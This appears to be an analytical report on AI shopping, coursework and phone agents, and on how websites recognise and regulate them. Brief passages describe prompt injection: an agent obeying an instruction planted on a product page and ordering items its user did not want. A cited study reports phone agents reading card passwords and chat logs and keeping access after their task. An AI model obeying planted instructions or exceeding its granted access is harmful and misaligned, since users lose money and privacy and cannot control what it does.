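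*Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about tickets for Hannah Montana concerts, is the least favorable comparison for Perplexity. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets before ordinary fans could. Goldman says the facts remain unclear, but he thinks the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. Ticketmaster still won against RMG on several legal grounds.

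If an agent's act counts as the customer's, it is hard to see why Ticketmaster could win against the toolmaker as well as the brokers. The brokers chose the concerts and wanted the tickets, just as a Comet user chooses a kettle. Their purchases did far more harm, because they took tickets that fans could then not buy. That harm is a reason to stop the purchases, but it does not determine who made them.

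RMG's service may differ technically from Perplexity's. Goldman mentions that RMG relayed purchase requests through many internet addresses associated with the company, which made the requests harder to block. If so, RMG's systems stood between its customers and Ticketmaster, whereas Perplexity's do not stand between its customers and Amazon. RMG might then have failed the Ninth Circuit's test even though its customers gave the orders.

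Alternatively, the two cases may involve different legal questions. Ticketmaster did not have to show that RMG had committed every act itself, because a company is sometimes liable for helping others do wrong. On this view, Perplexity can be liable for supplying and running a tool that it knows breaks Amazon's rules, even if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. This seems the better way to reconcile the cases, and it suggests that Amazon's remaining claims are stronger than its hacking claim was. Goldman warns that if courts instead try to decide when a provider has helped so much that it counts as the one acting, they will rule inconsistently and companies will spend heavily on defending themselves.

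Treating the customer as the actor also exposes customers to legal risk, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them for using Comet. A hacking claim against a customer would probably be weak. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose, and Amazon's customers are allowed into their own accounts. A claim for breach of contract would be easier to bring, but Amazon is more likely to interrupt the purchase or restrict the account than to sue.

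### Muse and the rules of other shops

Amazon acted against the next agent, Meta's Muse, without waiting for the courts. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had accepted.

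Amazon made much the same objections to Muse as it had to Comet. It said that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and ignored the personalisation built into Amazon's pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see the passwords or payment methods it uses from secure storage. These statements are compatible, because Meta's system could store a password that the model never sees, and Amazon could still object to Meta keeping it.

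Amazon can also use its terms without suing anyone. It uses the message to tell customers about a rule they may not have known, and the technical block to enforce it. According to TechSpot, Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

In November 2026, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* reported that some online retailers accepted agents that buy for customers, while Amazon and others blocked them. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, a Swedish report from later that month, found that an agent's chances of completing a purchase varied greatly between websites.

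Some bans concern placing the order more than the agent's presence. In 2025, Shopify, whose software runs many independent shops, added a notice to its shops' robots.txt files forbidding automated purchases without a final review step. In early 2026, eBay went further, revising its user agreement to prohibit "buy-for-me agents" without its permission, along with any automated process that tries to place orders without human review.

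A rule that requires a person to review orders lets customers delegate most of the work while keeping a check on mistakes. It would not satisfy Amazon, which also objects to what an agent reads and skips before checkout. A shop cannot easily tell whether a person has reviewed an order.

Etsy and Walmart instead made agreements with OpenAI in autumn 2025 to let customers buy their goods inside ChatGPT. With an agreement, the shop knows that an AI product is involved and can settle in advance how orders and payments will work. But the agreement covers only the companies that signed it, so a customer who prefers another company's agent still has to send it through the ordinary website, past checks such as Walmart's press-and-hold screen.

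## Automating coursework and phone apps

Teachers have more reason than Amazon to care whether the user is a person. A shop that fails to keep an agent out still makes a sale, but a teacher learns nothing about a student from a quiz that an agent completed.

### Google's homework button

Google Lens, a visual search tool nearly ten years old, began as a way to identify objects in photos and scan QR codes. In 2025, Google made it easier to reach in its Chrome browser. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A's* describes how a user clicks an icon in the search bar and places a bubble over part of a web page, and a sidebar shows an AI answer or explanation. A student can get the answer to a test question this way without typing or leaving the page. Dustin Stevenson, an English teacher in Los Angeles, learned of this from a student after others who had struggled all semester started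 getting A's.

In September 2025, a Google Lens button labelled "Homework help" appeared on quiz pages in Canvas, a learning management system that schools and universities use to set and collect coursework. Canvas's maker, Instructure, contacted Google about the button, according to the University of Missouri System (2025). Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post also wrote about it, and Google paused the feature. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, thinks Fowler's reporting may well have prompted the pause.

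The pause removed only the button. On 19 September, the University of California, Berkeley, told its teachers that students could still open Lens from Chrome's menu or choose "Ask Google about this page" in the address bar. *Google's Cheat Button Is Not Gone After All*, an issue of the academic-cheating newsletter The Cheat Sheet, quotes this notice and a reader who tested the menu option. The reader opened a quiz in a practice course, started Lens from the menu and easily got the answers. The reader's school had software to block websites during tests, but it did not stop Lens when opened this way. Canvas's quiz log recorded that the student had left the page, but a teacher with a large class would have to check many logs to notice.

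Google spokesman Craig Ewer told The Markup that Lens was unlikely to disappear from Chrome and that students valued it. Google had hidden the button but kept the feature. Hiding the button may still have reduced casual cheating, but any estimate of how much would be a guess without figures for Lens use before and after the pause.

Schools that manage their students' laptops could do more, because administrators can disable Lens on Chromebooks, the Google laptops common in American schools. Lens disappeared from the Chromebooks of Stevenson's students after he alerted the district. The district decided to keep it for students who had completed a lesson on digital literacy, because it also has good uses. Disabling Lens on school laptops doesn't affect students' own computers at home. William Heuisler, another Los Angeles teacher, now sets all tests and homework on paper.

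### Agents that do the whole assignment

Lens shows an answer that the student still has to enter, whereas a browser agent can enter it without the student ever opening the quiz. Mills, who teaches writing online, tried Perplexity's Comet in a free Canvas account with no real student data, and it immediately started on the quizzes. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes two similar demonstrations. David Wiley had OpenAI's agent log in to Canvas, check the to-do list, take a quiz and write a short assignment. Tim Mousel showed that such a tool could find and complete assignments that were due. Teachers often respond to cheating by making assignments more interesting, but Mills points out that students who delegate everything may never find out what the assignments were.

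The main purpose of Einstein, a product offered in early 2026, was to log in to Canvas and do a student's classwork, according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*. A journalist who tried it on a free online statistics course reported that it completed eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour, with a perfect score. It took one quiz 15 times, which many graded courses would not allow.

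Einstein's users must give it access to their university accounts. In Times Higher Education's *Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns*, the philosopher Damien Williams called this "extremely dangerous", because the same login opens students' email and financial aid pages. An agent in the student's own browser can avoid that risk by working in a session the student has already opened.

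Restrictions on the AI inside Canvas don't affect any of these tools, so leaving Instructure's own agent switched off doesn't stop Comet. Instructure's agent acts through more than 500 Canvas APIs, and only administrators can switch it on, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*.

### What the makers of course software can block

In *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a post on Instructure's user forum, a customer asked the company to block every agent that a university had not approved. Renee Carney of Instructure replied that universities can already stop most unauthorised programs from using the API by restricting students' ability to create the access tokens these programs need. Against an agent in a browser where the student has logged in, Carney could suggest only supervised exams, special exam browsers and assignments that AI does less well. Mills reports that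 Instructure had marked an earlier, similar request "Will not consider". The company has also said that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents", according to The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat*.

The maker of Blackboard, a competing system, takes the same position. Its *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) explains that an agent uses the student's account, so its actions look like ordinary student activity. It concludes that no maker of course software can reliably detect an agent, "much less block one", without help from the companies that build agents. Blackboard wants those companies to have their agents attach a cryptographic signature to each request. If they do, it promises to give universities tools for tracking agents.

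The Cheat Sheet's *LMS Says It Cannot Help You Stop AI Agents* doubts that blocking is impossible and asks whether these companies want to do it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria were able to tell browsing agents from people, which gives the doubt some support. But a university needs a more accurate detector than a shop does, because a false alarm could lead to a misconduct charge. Suppose that agents take 200 of 10,000 quizzes, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 2 per cent of the quizzes students took themselves. It would flag 190 quizzes taken by agents and 196 taken by students. Blackboard is probably right if "reliably" means accurately enough to punish someone. A teacher could still respond to a weaker signal by asking a student to explain an answer in person.

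Universities have more control during exams. A lockdown browser confines the student to the test and limits access to other software, including "some AI agents", according to the University of Kansas' *AI Agents*. At the University of Missouri, the remote exam-monitoring service Honorlock responded to the Chrome button by stopping students from continuing an exam until they had closed the Homework help sidebar and acknowledged that the tool was not allowed. In an earlier statement on Blackboard, Anthology said that genuine prevention requires control of the whole network or device. That may suit some schools, but university students mostly use their own laptops and study wherever they like.

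The most reliable check is to watch students do the work. Princeton ended more than a century of unsupervised exams after an AI cheating scandal. Online courses can't easily do the same. According to Mills, 57 per cent of California community college courses in 2023 were fully online, and many of their students have jobs or families that keep them from campus. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), written for those colleges, warns that a return to in-person or handwritten exams would be hardest on working adults and students with disabilities.

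### What AI companies have done about coursework

A New York Times investigation reported that the AI companies had done almost nothing by August 2026 to keep agents out of course software. *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly did not refuse to write a student's whole paper. Their makers neither stopped AI models from logging in to Canvas or Blackboard nor agreed to teachers' requests that agents identify themselves there.

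rawveg's *Six Words and a Login* quotes Perplexity as telling the newspaper that identification "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". The privacy argument has a little force, since a student with a disability might use an agent to get around a badly designed page and not want the university to know. But the university already knows whose account it is, and labelling the activity as software need not reveal what the student asked the agent to do. Perplexity doesn't seem to have explained how the label would make anyone less secure.

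AI companies also want students as customers. The Verge reports that Google and Perplexity gave students a free year of paid products and OpenAI gave away ChatGPT Plus around final exams. Perplexity also made Comet free for students, which removed one of the few barriers to using an agent for coursework. In *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI*, Watkins objects to a Comet advertisement in which a student promises to use AI to cheat or to get even with a professor.

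Mills suggests that the companies could instruct their agents not to complete work while logged in to a student's account in Canvas, Blackboard or a similar system. One reader replied that other businesses would soon sell tools without this instruction, and some already do. Watkins (2026), in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, shows a cheating tool called Silent Student and says that anyone can now build such a tool with AI. Still, a student who has a free agent from a big company may never look for Silent Student, so the instruction could prevent a good deal of casual use even if determined students got around it.

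Watkins has begun exploring how to include instructions for agents in course materials, alongside labels showing students how much AI an assignment allows. These instructions give an agent a rule it might otherwise never see. However, a note on a web page telling an agent to ignore what its user wants looks much like a planted instruction, which providers try to teach their agents to resist. The agent's provider would have to decide that the agent should follow teachers' notes, and find a way to recognise real ones.

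### How many students use agents this way

The demonstrations show that agents can complete real quizzes and assignments in Canvas, but not how often they succeed across a whole term, how good the work is, or how many students have tried it. Teachers ran several of the demonstrations on practice accounts, where nobody was watching for cheating. The New York Times found some students who had given an agent an entire online course. Its reporters also spoke to Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years and had begun to wonder whether she was just interacting with a bot.

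Many students could do this. Rawveg cites federal data for autumn 2024 in which about 55 per cent of American students in higher education took at least one online course, and 26.5 per cent studied entirely online. These figures don't measure how many students send an agent to their courses. Reagle's *Student AI use*, a professor's review of how students cheat, predicted at the end of the spring 2026 academic year that it would be another year or so before ordinary people used such agents. Yang and colleagues found that coursework was a leading use of Comet's agent, but some of those users may have wanted legitimate help.

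Universities can't settle the question from their own records either. If Canvas and Blackboard can't distinguish an agent from the student, their logs record the agent's activity as the student's. Researchers surveying students would have to ask specifically whether an agent had submitted the work, because a student who admits to "using AI" may only have asked a chatbot to explain a theorem.

### A phone that operates other companies' apps

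The Doubao phone came out on 1 December 2025 as a prototype called the Nubia M153. ByteDance's demonstration video showed the Doubao assistant comparing a product's price across several shopping apps and making a restaurant reservation. According to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), the assistant could operate the large Chinese shopping platforms Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, and the travel service Trip.com. The first batch of about 30,000 phones sold out at 3,499 yuan (roughly $500) each.

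Doubao needed no API from any of these companies because it used their apps the way the phone's owner would. Sacks traces this ability to an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software send taps and swipes to whatever app is open. The app receives each tap as if it came from a finger. Like a browser agent, the assistant works from successive images of the screen, which the phone uploads to a model on ByteDance's servers.

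An ordinary app can't get this permission, because Android isolates apps from one another and only the phone's manufacturer can grant such deep access. ByteDance therefore needed a partner. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 explains in *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026) that leading phone makers with their own AI models would let Doubao supply only individual functions. ZTE's Nubia brand, which sells few phones, was willing to go further.

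Other phone agents use Android's accessibility services, which are designed to help people with disabilities operate a phone. A Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, cited by Sacks, found that the agents could use these services to see card passwords and chat logs and to tap the screen without notifying the user. Some phones left the access on after the task ended. A phone maker that wants to avoid these methods can ask app companies for API access. Samsung mostly does so on its Galaxy S26, though it is developing a fallback that reads the screen and taps.

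### How the apps responded and what ByteDance withdrew

Within days, many of the apps stopped working properly with the phone. Users reported in early December that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and the assistant might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment service Alipay and several banks blocked the phone. The banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's and feared fraud.

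ByteDance gave way in stages, first disabling the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then withdrawing it from finance and payments, farming points or rewards, and competitive games. An agent that moves money can cause a large loss with one wrong tap. An agent that farms rewards all day takes money a company meant for people, and one that plays competitive games gives its owner an unfair advantage over human opponents. The restrictions cover only these uses, so the assistant can still read the screen and tap elsewhere.

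WeChat matters more to a phone's owner than any of these. People in China use it to talk to friends, make payments and bookings, and shop. Sacks asks whether anyone would buy a phone if it meant giving up a service so hard to live without.

### Data security or commercial territory

The app companies and their supporters say the dispute is about security. The assistant had a permission that gave it access to almost everything on the phone, and critics called it a "burglar" with "god's fingertips". It could see everything on the screen, including messages from people who had never agreed to let ByteDance see them. One user posted a video in which a bank balance appeared on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, publicly questioned whether it was safe to send a phone's screen to the cloud. ByteDance said it used the permission only with the user's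 explicit consent. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that ByteDance's servers processed the images without storing them, but users can't easily check this.

ByteDance's defenders think the app companies are protecting their business. Chinese apps earn money by keeping people inside them, where they see advertisements and offers, and an assistant that goes straight to the cheapest product skips most of that. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Tencent has had similar disputes before. According to a summary of Caixin's article, Tencent reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and blocked links from two rivals' office apps in 2020, citing privacy both times.

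The security explanation is strongest for banks, where one mistake is costly, and for WeChat, where the messages belong partly to someone else. It is weaker for the shopping and food delivery apps. ByteDance had removed payments from the assistant by the end of 2025, but nine months later these apps still would not let it even fill a cart. Alipay has opened its own portal through which agents can order food and use financial services, so it seems to object to agents it does not control. Amazon took a similar position when it blocked Comet while building its own shopping assistants. The shopping and food delivery apps could still cite privacy, since a cart page also shows a home address, which the phone would upload.

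ByteDance also owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which has a large shopping business, so a ByteDance assistant that chooses where to buy a kettle could favour Douyin. Sacks reports a proposal to treat such agents as gatekeepers under competition law and forbid them from steering users in this way.

### The dispute in late 2026

The second version of ByteDance's assistant asks for permission. ByteDance launched it to consumers on 14 September 2026, with the screen-operating function still in beta (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*). Two days later, Nubia began selling the first phone with the assistant, the NaviX Ultra, for 5,999 yuan.

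ByteDance also published a protocol called SAEP, which lets developers state whether agents may operate their apps and set different rules for particular pages and actions. For the first 30 days, Doubao was to operate other companies' apps only if those companies had agreed. After that, it would gradually begin operating apps whose makers had said nothing, depending on how risky each app was, but never those whose makers had refused, according to 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026). As with robots.txt, the other company has to object, and the agent's maker has to honour the objection.

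Most of the big companies objected. By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global. Tencent had 65 of them, Alibaba 23, the video company Kuaishou 14 and the delivery company Meituan 11. The rest included several banks, the three largest telecom operators and the AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi. The list doesn't include their reasons. Banks have obvious security worries, but DeepSeek and Kimi compete with Doubao, so security is less likely to be their only motive.

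Because of the refusals, the phone worked with some apps but not others. DoNews' *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026) describes reviews in which it ordered a taxi and booked flights and hotels across apps, but could not order food through Taobao, Meituan or JD.com, or like a post on WeChat. It could compare prices and fill a cart only on certain shopping platforms, and people joked that it was a phone for ByteDance's own apps. Some rivals had worried that Doubao would send customers to ByteDance, but their refusals left it with fewer other companies to send them to.

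On 24 September, some NaviX Ultra owners who signed in to Tencent's game Honor of Kings reported that they saw warnings about their device and were logged out. ByteDance said the assistant had not operated the game, and as of mid-October nobody had confirmed the cause. *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes that the question is now whether apps will let a model operate a phone, and that the answer is "mostly not yet".

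### Why the apps could shut the agent out and Canvas could not

The Chinese apps had the same problem as Blackboard, since their banks could not tell Doubao's taps from a customer's, just as Canvas cannot tell Comet's clicks from a student's. But the apps could still block the agent because it came on one unusual phone. An app can check which phone it is on and refuse to run, which shuts out both the agent and the phone's owner. Canvas runs in an ordinary browser on whatever computer the student owns, so a university that blocked Chrome to stop the agents inside it would also lock out most of its students.

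The app makers also had to deal with only one company, ByteDance, which wanted to sell more phones and could change the assistant on all of them when Tencent objected. A university has to deal with the makers of Comet, ChatGPT, Einstein and Silent Student, and Einstein's maker would have no product if it agreed to stay out of Canvas. Perplexity, which makes Comet, could agree more easily, but Canvas can't withhold anything as important to Perplexity as WeChat was to ByteDance.

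Tencent and Alibaba lose little business by blocking a phone when there are 30,000 of them. Blocking the same assistant on tens of millions of phones would turn away far more paying customers. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance has considered OPPO, vivo, Honor and other phone makers as partners. If some of them accept, the companies will face a problem closer to the universities', because they will have to identify the agent's actions on phones that most of their customers also use by hand.

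## How a website can recognise an agent

A website can try to recognise an agent by the name its software sends, by its behaviour on the page, or by a cryptographic signature on its requests. Unlike the name, which anyone can copy, a signature is practically impossible to forge. But an agent's provider can leave out both, and the website then has little except behaviour to identify the agent by.

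### User-agent strings

Browsers and other programs normally send a user-agent string with every page request. For example, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether websites are ready for agents sends "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; Cloudflare-AgentReadiness/1.0)". The website's software can look for a particular name in the string and admit, slow down or block the visitor.

The user-agent string is only text, so any program can send any name. Websites may also use it to decide how to display a page. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a standard proposed by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, points out that a provider may want its Chromium-based agent to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if the provider would also like websites to tell the agent apart. Other providers don't want their agents to be told apart. Perplexity, for example,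 refused to label Comet's agent.

A website's owner may not learn much even from an accurate user-agent string. *A Scanner Named ARWP* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes 56 requests that a blogger found in a website's logs in August 2026, all from something called "arwp-scanner/0.1". An automated traffic report listed it as a likely probe for WordPress, which the site does not use. The blogger traced the name to an open-source project, and the visitor's eight internet addresses to servers that GitHub, a platform for software developers, rents out for automated jobs. This showed which program had visited and where it ran, but not who had run it.

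### Behaviour

A website can also look for visits unlike a person's. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) lists some typical signs of a bot: many requests, very short gaps between them, and an apparent attempt to fetch the whole site. Gradient, an investor in companies that build browser agents, says some systems also score mouse movements and keystroke timing. Such behaviour revealed the agents that Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested, although Cloudflare missed most of them.

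Behaviour can show that software is probably operating the page, but not who provides the software or what the user asked for. It can also mislead a website about people. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) mentions visitors who use screen readers and employees whose company routes everyone's traffic through the same servers. A website that blocks any address making ten times as many requests as the others may therefore block a whole office. The signals that help a website spot an agent can also help it track people for advertising.

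Websites mostly developed these checks to stop fraud and other abuse, so an agent doing a harmless task can look like an attacker. Slides about the bot-checking service reCAPTCHA, presented to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describe agents as "guilty by association". A provider whose agents keep failing these checks has a reason to want its agents to be reliably identifiable.

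### Signing a request with Web Bot Auth

Cloudflare proposed such a method, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. Suppose that an agent wants to open a kettle's page in an online shop. Following Meunier and Major's draft, the process works like this:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
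2. For each request, the agent's software puts together a short text containing the shop's domain name, the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a code for the key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from this text, then sends the signature with the request, along with the web address where the shop can find the public key.
3. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone without the private key made the signature or if anyone has changed the signed text.
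4. The shop applies its own policy. It might let the agent read product pages but not place orders, limit it to a few requests a minute, or block it.

A company such as Cloudflare can do the checking for all the websites it protects, which saves a small shop from building anything itself.

The signature protects only what the agent signs. The draft requires the agent to sign very little beyond the shop's domain name, so a signature for the kettle's page could also be valid for the checkout page. To limit reuse, Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). An agent can also sign the exact page address and a number it uses only once. The signature still doesn't cover the contents of a submitted form unless the agent adds them. By default, a shop can therefore verify that a request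 came from a certain agent but not that the agent ordered one kettle rather than three.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that the sender holds a private key matching a public key at a particular web address. People often describe it as proof of who operates an agent, but they write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission for the request. A shop that knows OpenAI owns a certain domain can reasonably conclude that requests signed for that domain come from OpenAI's service. If the domain is unfamiliar, the shop learns only that the same party has come back, and that party can switch to a new domain at any time.

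A signature also doesn't show that an agent's instructions are proper. If an agent follows a planted instruction on a product page and orders things its user never wanted, its software signs those requests exactly as before. It would also sign the requests if a student sent the agent to take a quiz. The university would then know that software took the quiz, which Canvas can't detect today, but it would still need a rule and a way to enforce it.

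Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major say that an unsigned request tells a website nothing about the sender, not even whether it is a person or a program. *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of the IETF group developing the standard, expressly excludes techniques for distinguishing people from bots that do not take part. A browser agent that does not sign its requests therefore still looks like its user, unless its behaviour reveals that it is an agent.

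### Who signs in late 2026

Several large companies had adopted Web Bot Auth by September 2026, well before the standard was ready. According to Rijo's explainer, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and so does Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service other companies use to run agents. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its system experimental, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Shopify has added support.

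The formal standard is behind schedule. The IETF group planned to send finished specifications for approval in April 2026, but it did not adopt its first draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), until 1 September.

Adoption of signing also varies by type of agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that users direct, that runs on infrastructure or a remote browser that signs its requests, and that complies with Cloudflare's policy. This suits agents in the cloud, where the provider controls the computer. Comet, the agent at the centre of Amazon's lawsuit, sends requests from the customer's own browser, and signing is rare among agents of that kind.

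### Proving that a user approved a purchase

A shop that receives an order from a signed agent may still want proof that the customer agreed to it. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards, writes that today's checkout systems assume a person is present and offer little "verifiable evidence of user intent". If a customer disputes a charge for a kettle, the shop may know that someone used the account but not what the customer told the agent to buy.

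The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google donated to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, is designed to supply this proof through signed records called mandates. According to AP2's documentation, a checkout mandate covers the items and terms, and a payment mandate authorises the payment.

When the user is present, the agent fills the cart and the user then approves the exact purchase. UCP, a related standard for purchases through agents, requires the checkout mandate to include the full checkout terms and the shop's signature on them, so the user approves terms the shop has also signed. If the shop offered a kettle for $40 and later charged $60, or the user denied ordering it, the mandate would be strong evidence of what each had agreed to.

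If the user will be absent, they approve limits in advance, such as a steel kettle for no more than $50. The agent then finds a kettle within those limits and approves the final purchase itself. According to AP2's description of the two modes, the user has authorised a range of purchases rather than this specific one. Such a mandate could show that an $80 kettle broke the user's limit, but not that the agent chose well or that the user would have liked the kettle it bought.

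Mandates could help eBay, whose rules require a person to review each order that an automated process places. A mandate the user signed for the exact purchase would give eBay evidence of this review, though not proof that the user read the terms before approving them. A mandate that only sets limits on what the agent may buy would not satisfy the rule.

A mandate also doesn't require the seller to accept agents. Google gives the example of an agent buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, with no person present. As in the Hannah Montana case, this would harm other fans, whose interests aren't covered by a mandate between a buyer and a seller.

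Few people have paid this way so far. Lumar, a company that scans websites for their readiness for agents, rated adoption as "early pilots" in its *AP2* documentation in July 2026. An agent that uses the card saved in a customer's account produces no mandate.

The card industry is working on similar ideas. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has drafted a framework that would let banks and shops see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International announced a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework for recognising trusted agents. Each company keeps its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

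### The case for compulsory identification

Voluntary signing works when both sides benefit. A shop that welcomes agents can let signed ones past its bot checks, which gives providers a reason to sign. But if a shop wants to keep agents out, a signature only makes them easier to block, so the agents that shops and schools most want to recognise are the least likely to identify themselves. A legal requirement to sign could change this.

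Identification would also help to settle who is responsible if an agent exceeds the budget for a trip, buys something its user had ruled out, or discloses confidential information. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. A record of which agent acted, and with what authority, would help to determine whether the user, the provider or the shop should pay.

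Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that agents in the cloud have separated websites from their users. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare wants websites to be able to hold the agent, its provider and the user accountable, as they could if the user had visited directly. An agent can work all day and do many things at once, so it can cause problems that a person could not. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents, so it stands to gain if websites adopt this view. It has called for open standards rather than a law.

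Cloudflare's proposal could also benefit users of agents. If one person uses Meta's Muse for fraud and a shop can see only that the orders come from Muse, the shop may have to block everyone who uses it. Cloudflare now lets websites use a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for the user, to act against a single account behind a shared agent. The shop can then block the fraudster and keep serving other Muse users.

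### Objections to compulsory identification

A shop that can identify every agent can also favour some over others. Amazon could admit a partner's agent, block Perplexity's and continue to promote its own assistant, Rufus. Companies that check signatures for many websites could also become gatekeepers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that to join Cloudflare's trusted list, agents must apply, meet its policy and generate enough traffic. The policy may be reasonable, but the traffic requirement could hurt new companies, which would struggle to attract users if websites admitted only agents that already had many.

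Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials to limit such discrimination. An agent's provider would register with an organisation that checks whether it meets certain standards, and the agent could then prove to a website that it is approved without revealing which agent it is. The website could limit how many requests each agent makes, but it could not single out Perplexity's agent or audit what a particular agent had done. Their draft is early and has had little security analysis. The approving organisations could also become gatekeepers, especially if there were few of them.

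Whether this would be enough depends on why a website wants to recognise agents. A university that wants to keep all agents out of its quizzes only needs to know that a visitor is an agent, but a shop trying to trace a fraudulent order needs to know which agent placed it. If all agents had to reveal their provider, the university would get more information than it needs.

An agent's requests may reveal more than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs to know all of this. A website can identify an agent without identifying its user, and Meunier and Major's draft forbids tying a signing key to a particular person. But Flanagan worries that the information websites exchange to establish trust could let them connect one person's activities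 across many services. A code for each user, such as Cloudflare's, would carry this risk if every website received the same code. Giving each website a different code for the same user would reduce the risk.

Compulsory identification could also harm disabled people who use agents to operate badly designed websites, because a shop that blocks every identified agent would block them too. An exemption for assistive technology would help, but the shop would need to know who qualifies. Asking customers to prove a disability would be intrusive, and accepting any agent that claimed the exemption would make the block easy to avoid. Requiring shops to admit identified agents that disabled customers rely on would be simpler, but it would give shops less of the control they want from identification.

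Agents that run on the user's own machine are the hardest to cover. A provider could include its private key in every copy of the software, but a key that millions of people hold would prove little. It could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there, but it might then learn which pages every user's agent opens. Someone who runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw may have no provider to sign for them. A key they created themselves would identify one person on every site the agent visited, which the draft's privacy rule is meant to prevent. A law would also have to define when a browser becomes an agent, since a customer might choose a kettle by hand and ask the software only to fill in the address.

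Requiring agents to identify themselves is much easier to justify when large companies run them in the cloud, as with Muse and OpenAI's Dots. The companies control the software and can sign every request, and each user is hidden among many others. But a requirement that covered only these agents would give companies another reason, besides the Ninth Circuit's ruling, to move their agents into users' browsers.

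## Rules that target capabilities

A shop or school that can recognise an agent still has to decide what to forbid. Forbidding one product or button does little if the agent can use another, so some researchers want to govern AI systems by what they can do, whichever product they come in.

### The argument for capability rules

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several tools can produce the same result.
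2. A rule about one tool therefore leaves the others open.
3. The capability that produces the result stays the same from tool to tool.
4. So rules should apply to capabilities.

After Google hid its homework button, students could still open Lens from Chrome's menu or have Comet take the quiz. A limit on the ability to read a web page and answer the questions on it would have covered the button, Lens and Comet.

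*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper from Singapore, contains the clearest statement of the case for rules that target capabilities. It presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, for organisations that build or run agents. Khoo, Foo and Lee point out that an agent can search the web through any of several services, while a single connection to the software platform GitHub lets it both read and change code. They argue that separate controls for every tool would soon be outdated, inconsistent and too strict. They also think that people without technical training can judge the risks of what an agent does more easily than the risks of its tools.

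### How the framework works

Khoo and colleagues list 13 capabilities in three groups. Cognitive capabilities include planning and choosing tools. Interaction capabilities include searching the internet, making business transactions and "computer use", which means operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Operational capabilities include running code and changing files. Their framework also covers an agent's parts, such as its model and memory, and its design, such as who can access what.

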